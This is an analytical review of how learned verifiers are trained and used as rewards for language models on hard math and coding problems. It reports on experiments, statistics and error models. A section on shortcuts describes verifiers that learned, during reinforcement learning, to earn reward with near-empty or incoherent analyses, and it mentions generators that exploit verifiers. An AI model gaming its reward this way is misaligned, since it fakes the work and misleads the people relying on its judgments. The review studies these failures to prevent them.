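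To produce the rubrics, the team took an agent's five attempts at each of 38 easy competitions and told Claude which attempts ranked in the top or bottom quarter for their competition. Claude picked out behaviour that seemed to explain the results, and a further step grouped it into 17 rubrics. Under one of them, the agent should compare its first working model with at least one stronger type of model. The team added two rubrics about the use of repeated attempts and applied all 19, unchanged, to 54 harder competitions. The easy competitions mostly used tables of data, while the hard ones also included images, speech and molecules, so the two sets differed in subject as well as difficulty.

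During an attempt, the reviewer reads the agent's files, runs its own checks and estimates the probability that the work meets each rubric. The agent then receives a report on the relevant rubrics that it has probably failed. In one case the agent had to classify 158,538 voice clips, but a wrong file path made every clip load as silence, and the agent's log contained no error. The reviewer noticed that the predicted probabilities were identical for every clip and identified the cause and the fix.

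The agent's average position on the hard competitions' leaderboards was 14.8 percentile points higher with the full system than with an older setup that erased its files after each attempt. Much of that gain may have little to do with the rubrics, since on the easy tasks, keeping the agent's files between attempts accounted for 16.3 of the 24.5 points gained. Naik and colleagues report that the rubrics from easy tasks transfer to hard ones by themselves, and that letting the reviewer adapt them to each task helps further. But the reviewer was a strong general-purpose model that could presumably judge much of this work without the rubrics. The agent's weights also never changed, so the experiment is closer to selection than to training.

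### Using the verifier as a reward

For reinforcement learning, Sun and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter generators and ordinary process reward models, not the combined type that had been best at choosing solutions. Their main algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which works much like GRPO but compares each reward with a separate value model's prediction instead of with the rest of a group. They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of solutions and makes the better-scored one more likely relative to the other. They repeated DPO for up to five rounds, with new solutions each time.

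The table shows the percentage of test problems that each generator solved with a single answer. "Known answers" means a reward for matching the stored answer. "Easy answers and verifier" means that the verifier's score was the only reward on the hard questions.

| Data and method | Questions | Reward | Easy | Hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRM800K, before RL | – | – | 28.2 | 12.2 | 19.8 |
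| PRM800K, PPO | Easy | Known answers | 42.0 | 14.1 | 27.4 |
| PRM800K, PPO | All | Known answers | 42.0 | 10.7 | 25.6 |
| PRM800K, PPO | All | Easy answers and verifier | 45.4 | 14.9 | 29.4 |
| MetaMath, before RL | – | – | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| MetaMath, PPO | Easy | Known answers | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| MetaMath, PPO | All | Known answers | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |
| MetaMath, PPO | All | Easy answers and verifier | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
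| MetaMath, DPO | Easy | Easy answers and verifier | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| MetaMath, DPO | All | Easy answers and verifier | 49.6 | 10.7 | 29.2 |
| MetaMath, DPO | All | Known answers and verifier | 47.9 | 12.2 | 29.2 |

PPO with the verifier has the highest total on both datasets, though DPO on easy questions ties it on MetaMath. The 34.0 per cent also beat the previous best result for reinforcement learning, 33.0 per cent, from a model trained with labels at all five levels. Counting the hard problems separately seems to give much weaker support for easy-to-hard verification, though Sun and colleagues present the results as a success for it.

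The paper gives percentages, but the number of hard problems follows from them. If h is the share of hard problems in the test set, the scores before reinforcement learning with PRM800K imply

$$28.2\,(1 - h) + 12.2\,h = 19.8$$

so h is 0.525, or about 262 of the 500 problems. PPO on easy questions with known answers therefore solved 37 hard problems, and PPO on all questions with the verifier solved 39. On the easy problems they solved 100 and 108. MetaMath gives the same difference of two hard problems, 40 against 42. For an accuracy near 14 per cent on 262 problems, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, or five to six problems, so a difference of two could easily be chance.

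Most of the improvement over the starting generator was also on easy problems. With PRM800K, PPO with the verifier solved 48 more problems than the generator did before reinforcement learning, and 41 of the 48 were easy. PPO on easy questions, with no verifier in the reward, produced 33 of those 41 extra easy solutions and five of the seven extra hard ones.

### What the verifier contributed

Even the small advantage of the verifier runs over the easy-question runs is hard to interpret, because the verifier runs added both the hard questions and the verifier's step scores on easy questions. A PPO run on easy questions with both known answers and the verifier would separate the two effects, but the published results don't include one.

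The DPO experiments do include that comparison, and the result counts against the scheme. DPO on easy questions, using known answers and the verifier, reached 34.0 per cent, which tied for the best result in the study without any training on hard questions. The generator solved 39 hard problems before reinforcement learning, 42 after DPO on easy questions alone, and 28 when hard questions were added. The last figure is unlikely to be a misprint, because the preprint and the NeurIPS version both give it as 10.7 per cent, which agrees with the reported total.

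However, the cause may be DPO or how the team formed the pairs. Sun and colleagues say they paired two solutions only if their scores differed by more than 1. On an easy question, a solution's score was the verifier's rating, between 0 and 1, plus 1 if the answer was right. A hard question has no known answer, so the score could only be the rating. Two ratings can't differ by more than 1, so this rule would never have produced a pair from a hard question. Presumably the team used a different rule for hard questions, but the paper doesn't describe it.

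Training on hard questions also hurt performance when their true answers determined the generator's reward. With PRM800K, adding these questions to PPO lowered the number of hard problems solved from 37 to 28. This is probably because the generator solved only about one hard problem in eight, so most attempts received no reward and it had few successes to learn from.

The best argument for the verifier is that it outperformed true answers as a reward. On the same full set of questions, PPO with the verifier solved 39 hard problems using PRM800K, while PPO with true answers at every level solved 28. With MetaMath, the figures were 42 and 35. A learned verifier can't judge a final answer more reliably than an answer key, so its advantage probably comes from scoring individual steps, which gives the generator some guidance even when every attempt fails. The verifier may have judged steps in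 hard solutions well, or its step scores may have helped on easy questions and done little damage on hard ones.

The verifier may also have contributed more than it appears to, because the runs that rewarded only final answers may have benefited from it too. In PPO, the value model started as a copy of the reward model, and the paper describes no exception for those runs. If they followed the same procedure, their value model started with what the verifier had learned.

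A more serious problem for the scheme is that the team used answers to hard problems to choose which version of each generator to report. They kept the version that scored best on 500 validation problems, which came from all five levels. Given the mix of levels in MATH, more than half of these were probably hard. Their answers weren't used in the reward, but developers who have no answers to hard problems still couldn't choose a version this way. If a generator improved for 200 steps and then spent 300 learning to exploit the verifier, this method would pick a version from before the decline. The reported results are therefore closer to the best achievable in each run than to what a developer would get without answers to hard problems.

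Reinforcement learning changed how the PRM800K generator wrote. Sun and colleagues print its solutions, before and after PPO, to a problem that asks for the surface area in square inches of a cube with a volume of one cubic foot. Before PPO, the generator explained its reasoning in full sentences. Afterwards it wrote very short lines, most of them starting with "So". Both solutions gave the wrong answer, 6 square inches instead of 864. One example can't show how common the change in style was, but the new style would have been less like the solutions the verifier was trained on.

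### Learning from easy questions alone

The full scheme has to beat the simpler alternative of training the generator only on easy questions with known answers. Later work suggests that this alternative can work better than it did in the PPO runs on easy questions. In *Learning from Saturated Data*, Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) improved a small model on harder problems using only questions it already answered perfectly.

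The experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and long sums of whole numbers. The model wrote eight solutions to each question, and the researchers kept the question only if all eight were right. A reward for correctness can't separate such solutions, so the researchers ranked them by quality. One ranking came from the model's own comparisons of its solutions, and another came from a larger model, Qwen3-30B. A third put solutions with lower entropy first, where entropy measures how uncertain the model was about each next token.

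The training sums had three to six terms of three to six digits, while the harder test sums had six to ten terms of six to ten digits. Before training, the model solved 10.6 per cent of the test questions in one attempt. Training it to imitate its own correct solutions raised this to 14.6 per cent. With the team's best training method, accuracy reached 18.8 per cent using the model's own rankings, 19.7 per cent using the larger model's rankings and 22.4 per cent using entropy. Training with entropy therefore more than doubled accuracy on the harder sums without using a trained verifier or any hard questions.

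The results on GSM8K were more mixed, and its test questions weren't systematically harder than the training questions. Rankings from the larger model raised accuracy from 67.8 to 75.5 per cent with DPO. Under the method that had worked best on sums, the model's own rankings lowered accuracy to 55.4 per cent, even though every solution in the training data had reached the right answer. Those rankings had a correlation of −0.2 with the larger model's, so they tended slightly to favour solutions that the larger model, which was the better judge, had ranked lower.

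Hiss and colleagues didn't test the easy-to-hard scheme, because they trained no verifier and trained the generator only on easy questions. Their experiment is useful as a baseline. If training on easy questions alone can improve a generator this much on harder problems, a study that adds hard questions and a verifier has to show a larger gain.

### From choosing to training

When a verifier is used to select an answer by weighted voting, hundreds of scores go into one decision and many of the errors cancel, as they did in the robot problem. Reinforcement learning rewards each solution by its own score, so a kind of wrong solution that the verifier consistently overrates can become more common.

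The process reward models used for training were also worse at judging whole solutions than the combined models that gave the best selection results. Sun and colleagues tested their PRM800K verifiers on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The process reward model judged 63.5 per cent of solutions correctly and the combined model 74.4 per cent. On individual steps, the process reward model scored 80.4 per cent. Best-of-n probably indicates how a verifier will behave as a reward better than weighted voting does, because best-of-n and reward training both rely on the scores of single solutions. In best-of-n selection, the process reward model had already done worse than a majority vote on hard problems.

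With 1,024 solutions per hard problem, weighted voting with the process reward model solved 22.8 per cent of the problems, and majority voting solved 19.2 per cent. After PPO with the same kind of verifier, the generator solved 14.9 per cent with one answer per problem, compared with 14.1 per cent after PPO on easy questions without the verifier's reward. The voting and PPO totals aren't comparable because they used very different amounts of computation. But the verifier added 3.6 points when it was used to select answers, while its reward and the hard questions together added at most 0.8 points in PPO.

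No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the full scheme, which trains a generator with reinforcement learning on hard questions and rewards it with a reference-free verifier trained only on easy ones. A convincing repeat would compare training with and without the hard questions, using the same verifier reward in both cases and only easy problems to decide when to stop training. It would also need a much larger test set or a much larger effect. Separating 14.1 from 14.9 per cent by two standard errors would take about 15,000 hard test problems if the two generators' results were independent, and MATH has only 12,500 problems at all levels. Testing both generators on the same problems would reduce that number, by an amount that depends on how often they succeed on the same ones.

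## How the verifier's training data affect its reach

Sun and colleagues tested how well a verifier trained on easy problems works on harder ones, but they varied its training data little. Other teams have since varied it more, and their results give some idea of what data a developer should collect. They mostly measured the verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of labeled solutions. Only two of the studies below also trained a generator on the verifier's scores, and in both, the verifier's test results poorly predicted how well the generator performed.

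### Range of difficulty

Nobody appears to have published the obvious experiment, which would train one verifier on easy problems and another on the same number of problems from the whole range, then compare them on hard ones. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes training five generators (models that solve problems), each on one difficulty level, and testing them all on an equal mix of levels. Models trained on the two hardest levels could still solve easy problems, but what models learned on easier levels didn't transfer to harder ones. This fits the finding by Kordi and colleagues that transfer weakens as the gap in difficulty grows. These results suggest that developers should label some problems near the limit of what people can grade, even if easy ones cost less to label. But Razin and colleagues' models learned to judge Hamiltonian cycles without learning to produce them, so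 results for generators may not hold for verifiers.

Solutions to harder problems can also be too long for the verifier to read. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a verifier that reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software fault and predicts whether the fix works. The hardest tasks usually produce the longest records. Raising the verifier's length limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens increased the share of attempts it could score from 12.5 to 99.5 per cent, and best-of-32 accuracy rose from 67.4 to 73.0 per cent.

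### Diversity of solutions and their authors

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, built a training set around diversity. Their verifier reads a competition problem and a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, then judges whether the whole proof is correct. They varied three things:

- **The source of the problem.** Most problems came from OlympiadBench (a collection of olympiad problems), the USA Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam competition for undergraduates.
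- **The way of producing the proof.** A model wrote a proof from scratch, rephrased a reference proof, or filled in steps that the team had hidden from one. The team also used reference proofs and some students' work.
- **The model that wrote it.** The team used DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The team called each combination of the three a slice. To label the proofs, three models gave five judgments on each one, and the team kept only proofs on which all five agreed. People then checked a sample from each slice in three rounds, which required 75, 80 and 90 per cent agreement with the models' labels. The team discarded every slice that failed a round and accepted 18 of 30, with average agreement of 94.3 per cent. The final set has 20,904 examples. The audit took under 100 hours of human work, compared with an estimated 1,200 hours to label everything by hand.

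Yang and colleagues then trained verifiers of three sizes with reinforcement learning, starting from Qwen3 models that had learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's output. The table gives the percentage of proofs each verifier judged correctly before and after training, on three test sets labeled by people. The team's own set has 238 proofs, and the outside benchmarks OPC and ProofBench have 292 and 435.

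| Parameters | Own test set | OPC | ProofBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 71.6 → 76.8 | 70.8 → 75.7 | 59.3 → 67.5 |
| 14 billion | 71.9 → 79.0 | 69.4 → 77.4 | 59.8 → 68.5 |
| 32 billion | 72.5 → 82.4 | 70.2 → 81.3 | 56.9 → 69.4 |

The gains on the outside benchmarks are about as large as on the team's own test, so the verifiers learned more than the quirks of one collection. But all three sets use competition problems, so the results don't measure transfer to harder mathematics or a new subject.

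The smallest verifier's accuracy on the 97 wrong proofs in the team's test set works out at about 57 per cent after training, up from 44 per cent before. Combined with its overall accuracy, this implies that it accepted about 90 per cent of correct proofs both before and after. Training taught it to reject more wrong proofs without rejecting more correct ones, but it still accepted about 43 per cent of the wrong ones.

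To test whether diversity in the training data mattered, the team retrained the 8-billion-parameter verifier three times, each time reducing one kind of variety. Accuracy fell from 76.8 to 69.9 per cent with fewer ways of producing proofs, below its level before training. It fell to 72.9 per cent with fewer problem sources and to 74.1 per cent with fewer models writing the proofs. The number of training steps stayed the same, but the three reduced sets kept only 32, 44 and 39 per cent of the examples, or roughly 6,700 to 9,200.

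That reduction could account for much of the loss. In Shum and colleagues' experiments with code, verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 examples sometimes made worse choices as the number of attempts to choose from grew, and performance kept improving up to about 25,000 examples. The amount of data can't explain all the results of the proof experiment, because the run with 39 per cent of the data beat the run with 44 per cent. Training a verifier on an equally small random sample of the full set would have shown how much of the loss came from having less data.

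A comparison with another verifier, OPC-R1-8B, suggests that verifiers do better on tests that resemble their training data. OPC-R1-8B started from the same model as the 8-billion-parameter ProofVerifier but learned from about 3,000 human-labeled proofs from the OPC project. It scored 82.0 per cent on the OPC test, against 75.7 for ProofVerifier, but only 64.6 per cent on the ProofVerifier test, worse than the model it started from. Yang and colleagues credit the scale and diversity of their data for ProofVerifier's higher average, but the two teams also trained their models differently.

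Changing only the style of the proofs had a large effect too. The team had Gemini 3 Pro rewrite their test proofs in the style of a mathematics forum, a textbook or a research article, and the 8-billion-parameter verifier's accuracy fell from 76.8 per cent to 58.2, 68.5 and 67.5 per cent respectively. The team describe the verifier as robust because it still beat the untrained model by 1.5 to 3.3 points. For a verifier used as a reward, the loss seems more important than that margin, since generators change their style during training. Some of the loss may come from the rewriting itself, because a terse forum version of a correct proof could leave out a necessary step.

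Shum and colleagues found that code verifiers benefited modestly from training on attempts by more than one model. They trained verifiers on attempts by the generator they would later judge, on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4, or on both. Training on both was best for separating successful from failed attempts with each of the two generators tested, though with the stronger generator it was slightly worse for picking the single best attempt. Mixing collections of software tasks didn't help in the same way, since verifiers trained on three collections did no better on either measure than those trained on the best one alone.

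### Realism of the wrong solutions

A verifier trained only on crude errors may miss the subtle ones a good generator makes. Zhou and colleagues found that wrong solutions from stronger generators were harder to detect, even with a verifier of 235 billion parameters.

Realistic errors are also difficult to label. Yang and colleagues got their most human-like mistakes by having models fill in hidden steps of a reference proof. Each resulting proof is mostly correct but may overlook a condition or treat an easy case as the general one. Of the 11 slices made this way, seven failed the human audit, compared with five of the other 19. The audit made the labels more reliable partly by discarding the errors that would probably have been most useful for training the verifier. Requiring five unanimous judgments probably had a similar effect. Of the 7,003 wrong proofs in the final set, 1,489 are deliberately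 easy to reject, such as refusals and empty answers.

*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models' failed attempts to prove theorems, many of them difficult, as wrong proofs instead of asking for mistakes. Even genuine failures can contain phrases that reveal the error, and a verifier trained on them could have learned to look for those phrases instead of the error itself. The team therefore removed any wrong proof whose first faulty step contained a phrase such as "does not follow". This filter removed 55.2 per cent of the wrong proofs from an earlier version of their procedure and 2.3 per cent from the final one.

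Neither team trained one verifier on realistic errors and another on artificial ones with everything else equal, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Where the labels come from

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test of label quality in *ScalePRM*. They collected about 64,000 solutions to 8,000 mathematics problems of mixed difficulty and had Qwen3-32B label every step. In one version, it checked each solution once. In another, it checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided each step's label. In a third, it saw the correct final answer while checking. They then trained the same 14-billion-parameter model on each set of labels.

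The researchers tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, in which a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on wrong solutions and on right ones. Verifiers trained on labels from single checks scored 63.9, those trained on majority votes 67.5, and those trained on checks with the known answer 66.4. On 788 steps that the researchers labeled themselves, the single checks agreed with them 76 per cent of the time and the majority votes 89 per cent. Majority voting therefore removed about half the disagreement and raised the F1 score by 3.6 points.

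Giving the labeling model the correct answer helped less than one might expect. Rahman and colleagues explain that the model tended to approve flawed steps when the solution's final answer was right and reject sound steps when the final answer was wrong. The comparison is a little unfair, since labeling with the answer seems to have used one check per solution instead of 16. Voting across multiple checks also can't remove mistakes that the labeling model makes consistently.

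Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues took their labels from Lean, software that checks proofs written in a formal language. For each theorem, a Claude model wrote a proof in numbered steps, each with a sentence of prose and a line of Lean code. Lean checked the code, and the researchers labeled the prose correct for steps before the first failure and wrong from the failing step onward. The verifier was given only the prose. This labeling method produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labeled steps, without human annotation.

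These labels are inexact because Lean code can fail even when the mathematics is sound. In an audit before the final filtering, Claude Opus 5 disputed one of the 52 proofs labeled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labeled wrong. The team then removed proofs whose first failure seemed to lie in the Lean code. In each of the two largest classes of error that remained, the auditor still judged 13 of 30 flagged steps to be sound. Most of the remaining label errors are correct steps marked wrong, which could make a verifier too strict.

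The team trained three copies of Qwen3-4B with the same method for 500 updates each. The first learned from these data and the second from PRM800K's human step labels. The third only practised solving problems and received a reward for correct final answers. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a column because the benchmarks use different measures.

| Training | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
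| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| PRM800K | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Solving only | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| LeanPRM | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |

Training on LeanPRM gave better results than training on PRM800K on four of the five benchmarks. One of the four, LeanPRM-Bench, was made with the same procedure and Claude models as the LeanPRM training data, so the leads of 9.7 points on Hard2Verify, 9.4 on IMO-GradingBench and 4.1 on PRMBench are stronger evidence. On ProcessBench, PRM800K led by 8.1 points, and training on LeanPRM had almost no effect. ProcessBench consists of short solutions much like those in PRM800K, while Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench contain difficult proofs. As with OPC-R1-8B, each verifier did best on the kind of writing it had trained on.

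Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute most of the ProcessBench gap to different labeling rules, though they haven't tested this. Under their rules, an unjustified step is wrong, but under ProcessBench's rules it is wrong only if the missing justification affects whether the solution is valid. They also acknowledge that they can't separate the benefit of Lean's labels from the benefit of training on proofs. Separating the two would require training on the same proofs with labels from another model.

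The improvement was much smaller when the verifier had to choose among several proofs. Given 16 proofs of an olympiad problem, the LeanPRM verifier picked a correct one 35.9 per cent of the time, compared with 33.2 per cent for the PRM800K verifier and 32.4 per cent for a random choice. The PRM800K verifier accepted about 79 per cent of all proofs, although only 30 per cent were correct, so its choices were close to random.

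### Balance of right and wrong

Shum and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts from 2:1 to 1:8. They measured the effect on AUC, expected calibration error and best-of-32 accuracy. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen successful attempt scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Expected calibration error is the average gap between the verifier's predicted probability of success and the actual success rate.

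On attempts by the smaller of two generators, changing the ratio of correct to wrong training examples from 2:1 to 1:8 lowered AUC from 0.805 to 0.778 and best-of-32 accuracy from 62.0 to 60.2 per cent. Calibration error rose from 0.080 to 0.349. With the larger generator, a ratio of 1:4 gave the best selection accuracy despite poor calibration. The balance of the data therefore had a large effect on the size of the scores but only a small effect on their order. Under GRPO, a verifier that scores everything low should do little harm. The team recommend 2:1, but they didn't train generators to compare the ratios. The ProofVerifier data have almost the same balance, with 13,901 correct proofs and 7,003 wrong ones.

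Training data can be balanced between correct and wrong proofs overall but strongly imbalanced within each source. In the LeanPRM data, 75 per cent of the proofs from one large collection of theorems are wrong, and 94 per cent of those from the other are correct. A verifier that learned to recognise the collection could guess the verdict correctly about 84 per cent of the time without checking any mathematics. To prevent this, the team repeated the less common kind of proof within each source until there were equal numbers of correct and wrong proofs.

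### Labels for outcomes, steps and explanations

Rahman and colleagues trained three verifiers on the same majority-vote data. The first gave only an overall verdict, the second labeled every step before the verdict, and the third also explained each step label. They then used each verifier's verdicts as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter generator. The generator's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems was 33.5 per cent with the first verifier, 34.0 with the second and 41.1 with the third. Step labels alone made almost no difference, but explanations seemed to help a lot, as they did when Zhang and colleagues used verifiers for selection.

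The size of that benefit is uncertain. The 41.1 and 34.0 per cent come from the team's training curves, but the team's main results imply averages of 45.1 and 42.1 per cent on the same three sets. Two of those sets have only 30 questions each, and the third verifier leads by one question on each. Step labels did help when they were used directly in the reward. In one version, the update ignored correct steps in rejected solutions and faulty steps in accepted ones, and the average on the training curves rose from 41.1 to 44.0 per cent.

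Explanations written by other models aren't always good training data. Before reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues trained their verifier to imitate the labeling models' reasoning, and its own reasoning got worse. They suspect it copied superficial habits. Their starting model had already learned to reason at length, unlike the one Rahman and colleagues used, so it may have had less to gain from imitation.

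### Shortcuts learned in training the verifier

A verifier trained with reinforcement learning can learn to earn rewards without checking solutions properly. In Yang and colleagues' setup, the verifier wrote a long analysis and then a verdict, and received a reward only if the verdict matched the label. The verifier could therefore write a worthless analysis and still receive a reward by guessing the verdict correctly.

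The first shortcut involved response length. Early in training, the verifier tended to accept proofs after a brief comment and reject them after a longer search for the error. Standard GRPO gives every response in a group the same total weight, so each token of a short response gets more. If a group contains one response of 200 tokens and one of 1,800, each token in the short response has nine times the weight of a token in the long one. When brief acceptances happened to be right, training reinforced them strongly, and the verifier drifted towards giving verdicts with almost no analysis, though its reward could still look good.

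Giving every token the same weight caused the opposite problem. The long response in the example would then get 90 per cent of the total weight, and in practice the verifier's analyses became long and repetitive. The team's fix was to blend the two rules. For a group of G responses, where |o_i| is the length of response i, each of its tokens gets the weight

$$w_i = \eta\,\frac{1}{G\,|o_i|} + (1-\eta)\,\frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} |o_j|}$$

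They set η to 0.6, which gives the short response in the example 34 per cent of the total weight and the long one 66 per cent.

The second problem was that incoherent analysis could still end in the right verdict. In one case, the verifier repeatedly went back and forth between writing "True" and "False", described the proof as messy, and then correctly rejected it. Rewarding such responses made them more common, and in the failures the team inspected, performance often collapsed within 5 to 10 updates after they appeared. The team therefore had DeepSeek-V3.1 screen each analysis for repetition, irrelevant remarks and abrupt conclusions, and withheld the reward if it found any. The screen flagged between 0.6 and 2.0 per cent of responses in a sampled period. With both fixes, training remained stable for more than 300 updates.

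Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues guarded against a simpler shortcut, giving every step the same label. For a wrong proof, they calculated the fraction of correct steps that the verifier labeled correct and the fraction of faulty steps that it labeled faulty, and multiplied the two. If a proof contains both kinds of step, giving them all the same label makes one of the fractions zero, and therefore the product too. This product determined 70 per cent of the reward, and the overall verdict determined the rest.

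### Learning to solve and learning to judge

The solving-only model in the LeanPRM comparison improved from 30.0 to 47.5 per cent on its own validation problems but became no better at judging proofs. It did slightly worse on all four outside benchmarks than before training. Zhou and colleagues found that models which solve more problems tend to judge better, but they were comparing different models. Further training in solving may not improve a given model's judgment.

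Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among existing models with *FormalRewardBench*, a benchmark of 250 pairs of Lean proofs, one correct and one wrong in each. Lean can already identify the correct proof, but it gives no credit for partial progress, which the team hope learned reward models can provide. A model passes a pair only if it picks the correct proof in both orders of presentation, so random guessing scores 25 per cent. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 59.8 per cent. Selene-1-70B, which was trained to compare responses in general, scored 44.4 per cent. The best model trained specifically to write Lean proofs, Gödel-Prover-V2-32B, scored 24.4 per cent.

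The training data may explain this. The specialised provers were trained to produce correct proofs, which required little ability to recognise wrong ones. Judge models are trained on pairs of better and worse responses from many subjects, and Ulusan and colleagues suggest that this teaches evaluation skills that carry over to Lean. They also suggest that writing a proof and finding a fault in one may require different skills. They tested none of these explanations, and the models differ in size and starting point as well as in training data.

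Much of the judge models' lead also comes from one easy category. In 50 of the pairs, the wrong "proof" is Python code instead of Lean, so a model can reject it without following any mathematics. Selene got 96 per cent of these right and Gödel-Prover 46 per cent. On the other four categories, Selene averaged 31.5 per cent and Gödel-Prover 19 per cent. CompassJudger-14B, another judge model, beat Gödel-Prover by 11 points overall but also averaged 19 per cent without the Python pairs. General training in judging evidently helped models notice that an answer was in the wrong language, but there is much less evidence that it helped them find errors in proofs. Claude Opus 4.5 may have had a separate advantage, since it generated the errors in the benchmark.

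### Test accuracy and quality as a reward

In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, the verifier that labeled and explained steps was a better reward than the one that only labeled them, even though it scored lower on ProcessBench (65.7 versus 67.5). A developer choosing between them by ProcessBench score would have picked the wrong one.

Shum and colleagues found a more serious problem with using best-of-n to judge verifiers. Two of their early verifiers improved best-of-n selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but when used as rewards, the first produced steady improvement and the second made training collapse. The second had an AUC 0.095 lower and about three times the calibration error, so either weakness could be responsible. In a later comparison on Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a generator trained with a poorly calibrated verifier solved 15.0 per cent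 of tasks, against 31.3 per cent for one trained with the team's final verifier. The team don't say which features of the training data made some verifiers worse.

Controlled comparisons of verifiers' test accuracy show that less noisy labels help, that the balance of right and wrong examples affects calibration more than ranking, and that practice in solving problems doesn't teach a model to judge solutions. The evidence for diverse proofs and for Lean's labels is only suggestive, because the amount or kind of data changed at the same time. The evidence for realistic errors and for the range of difficulty is weaker still. Only the comparison of verdicts, step labels and explanations also covers training a generator, and the generator's practice problems came from the same collection as the verifier's. None of the other data conditions has had a controlled test in reinforcement learning,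 even on problems of familiar difficulty.

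## What a verifier's errors do to training on hard problems

Even if a verifier has the same error rates on easy and hard problems, it can be a good reward on the easy ones and a poor reward on the hard ones, because the generator is right less often on hard problems.

Suppose a verifier accepts 90 per cent of correct solutions (its true positive rate) and 5 per cent of wrong ones (its false positive rate). In 1,000 attempts at a problem that the generator solves 60 per cent of the time, the verifier accepts 540 of the 600 correct solutions and 20 of the 400 wrong ones, so about 96 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct. In 1,000 attempts at a problem that the generator solves 2 per cent of the time, it accepts 18 of the 20 correct solutions and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so only about 27 per cent of the accepted solutions are correct.

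With these error rates, most accepted solutions are wrong whenever the generator succeeds less than about 5 per cent of the time. At a 2 per cent success rate, a verifier that accepted every correct solution would raise the share of accepted solutions that are correct only from 27 to 29 per cent. To raise that share to 90 per cent, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.2 per cent. Yang and colleagues' smallest proof verifier accepted about 90 per cent of correct proofs and 43 per cent of wrong ones. If those rates held at a 2 per cent success rate, about 4 per cent of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

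GRPO then amplifies these verdicts. If the verifier accepts one solution in a group of 16, that solution gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, whether or not it is correct, and the others get −0.26 each. At a 2 per cent success rate, about 38 per cent of groups would have exactly one accepted solution, and that solution would be wrong in 73 per cent of those groups. A perfect verifier would accept nothing in 72 per cent of groups, so the generator would learn nothing from them. The imperfect verifier accepts nothing in only 33 per cent of groups, but most of the extra updates this produces reward incorrect solutions.

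### Why random errors mostly slow learning

It seems to follow that the generator must get worse, but it doesn't if the errors are random. Suppose the verifier's chance of accepting a solution depends only on whether the solution is correct. If s is the generator's success rate, then

$$\text{expected reward} = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR})\,s$$

In the example, the expected reward rises from 0.067 at a 2 per cent success rate to 0.084 at 4 per cent, so the generator still gets more reward by solving more problems. Subtracting the average reward at 2 per cent leaves a correct solution with 0.833 on average and a wrong one with −0.017. Training reinforces the 49 accepted mistakes but discourages the 931 rejected ones, and the second effect is larger. The accepted mistakes have nothing in common that the generator could learn to repeat.

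Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled how the probability of wrong solutions changes during training when the verifier makes errors. In their model, the direction of learning depends only on the verifier's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR), known as Youden's index. The probability of wrong solutions falls towards zero if the index is positive and rises towards one if it is negative. If the index is zero, the probability has no tendency to rise or fall. Their experiments on programming tasks with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

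Slower learning can still mean much slower learning, especially on hard problems. The expected difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions shrinks by a factor of TPR − FPR, which is 0.85 in the example. But GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and false acceptances increase that deviation when successes are rare. In a large group, the strength of the learning signal relative to a perfect verifier's is roughly

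$$(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{a(1-a)}}$$

where a is the share of solutions that the verifier accepts. This comes to 0.84 at a 60 per cent success rate and 0.48 at 2 per cent. Getting an equally clear signal would therefore take about 1.4 times as many solutions as with a perfect verifier on the easier problem, and about 4.4 times as many on the harder one.

On a single problem, training still favors correct solutions after dividing by the standard deviation, as long as TPR − FPR is positive and the errors are independent. This is because, in a group with mixed verdicts, accepted solutions get a positive advantage and rejected ones a negative advantage, and the verifier accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. But the division gives extra weight to problems with nearly unanimous verdicts. If TPR − FPR is negative on some of those problems, they can do more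 harm than you would expect from the verifier's average error rates.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports two findings from Zhou and colleagues that contradict the strong assumption that errors depend only on correctness. One verifier rejected 49 per cent of correct solutions to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6 per cent for the easiest quarter. The share of wrong solutions it rejected fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the models generating them became stronger. If the worse results from both comparisons held together, the verifier would accept 51 per cent of correct solutions and 83 per cent of wrong ones, and training would favour the wrong ones. This is a risk inferred from two separate comparisons, rather than a measured result.

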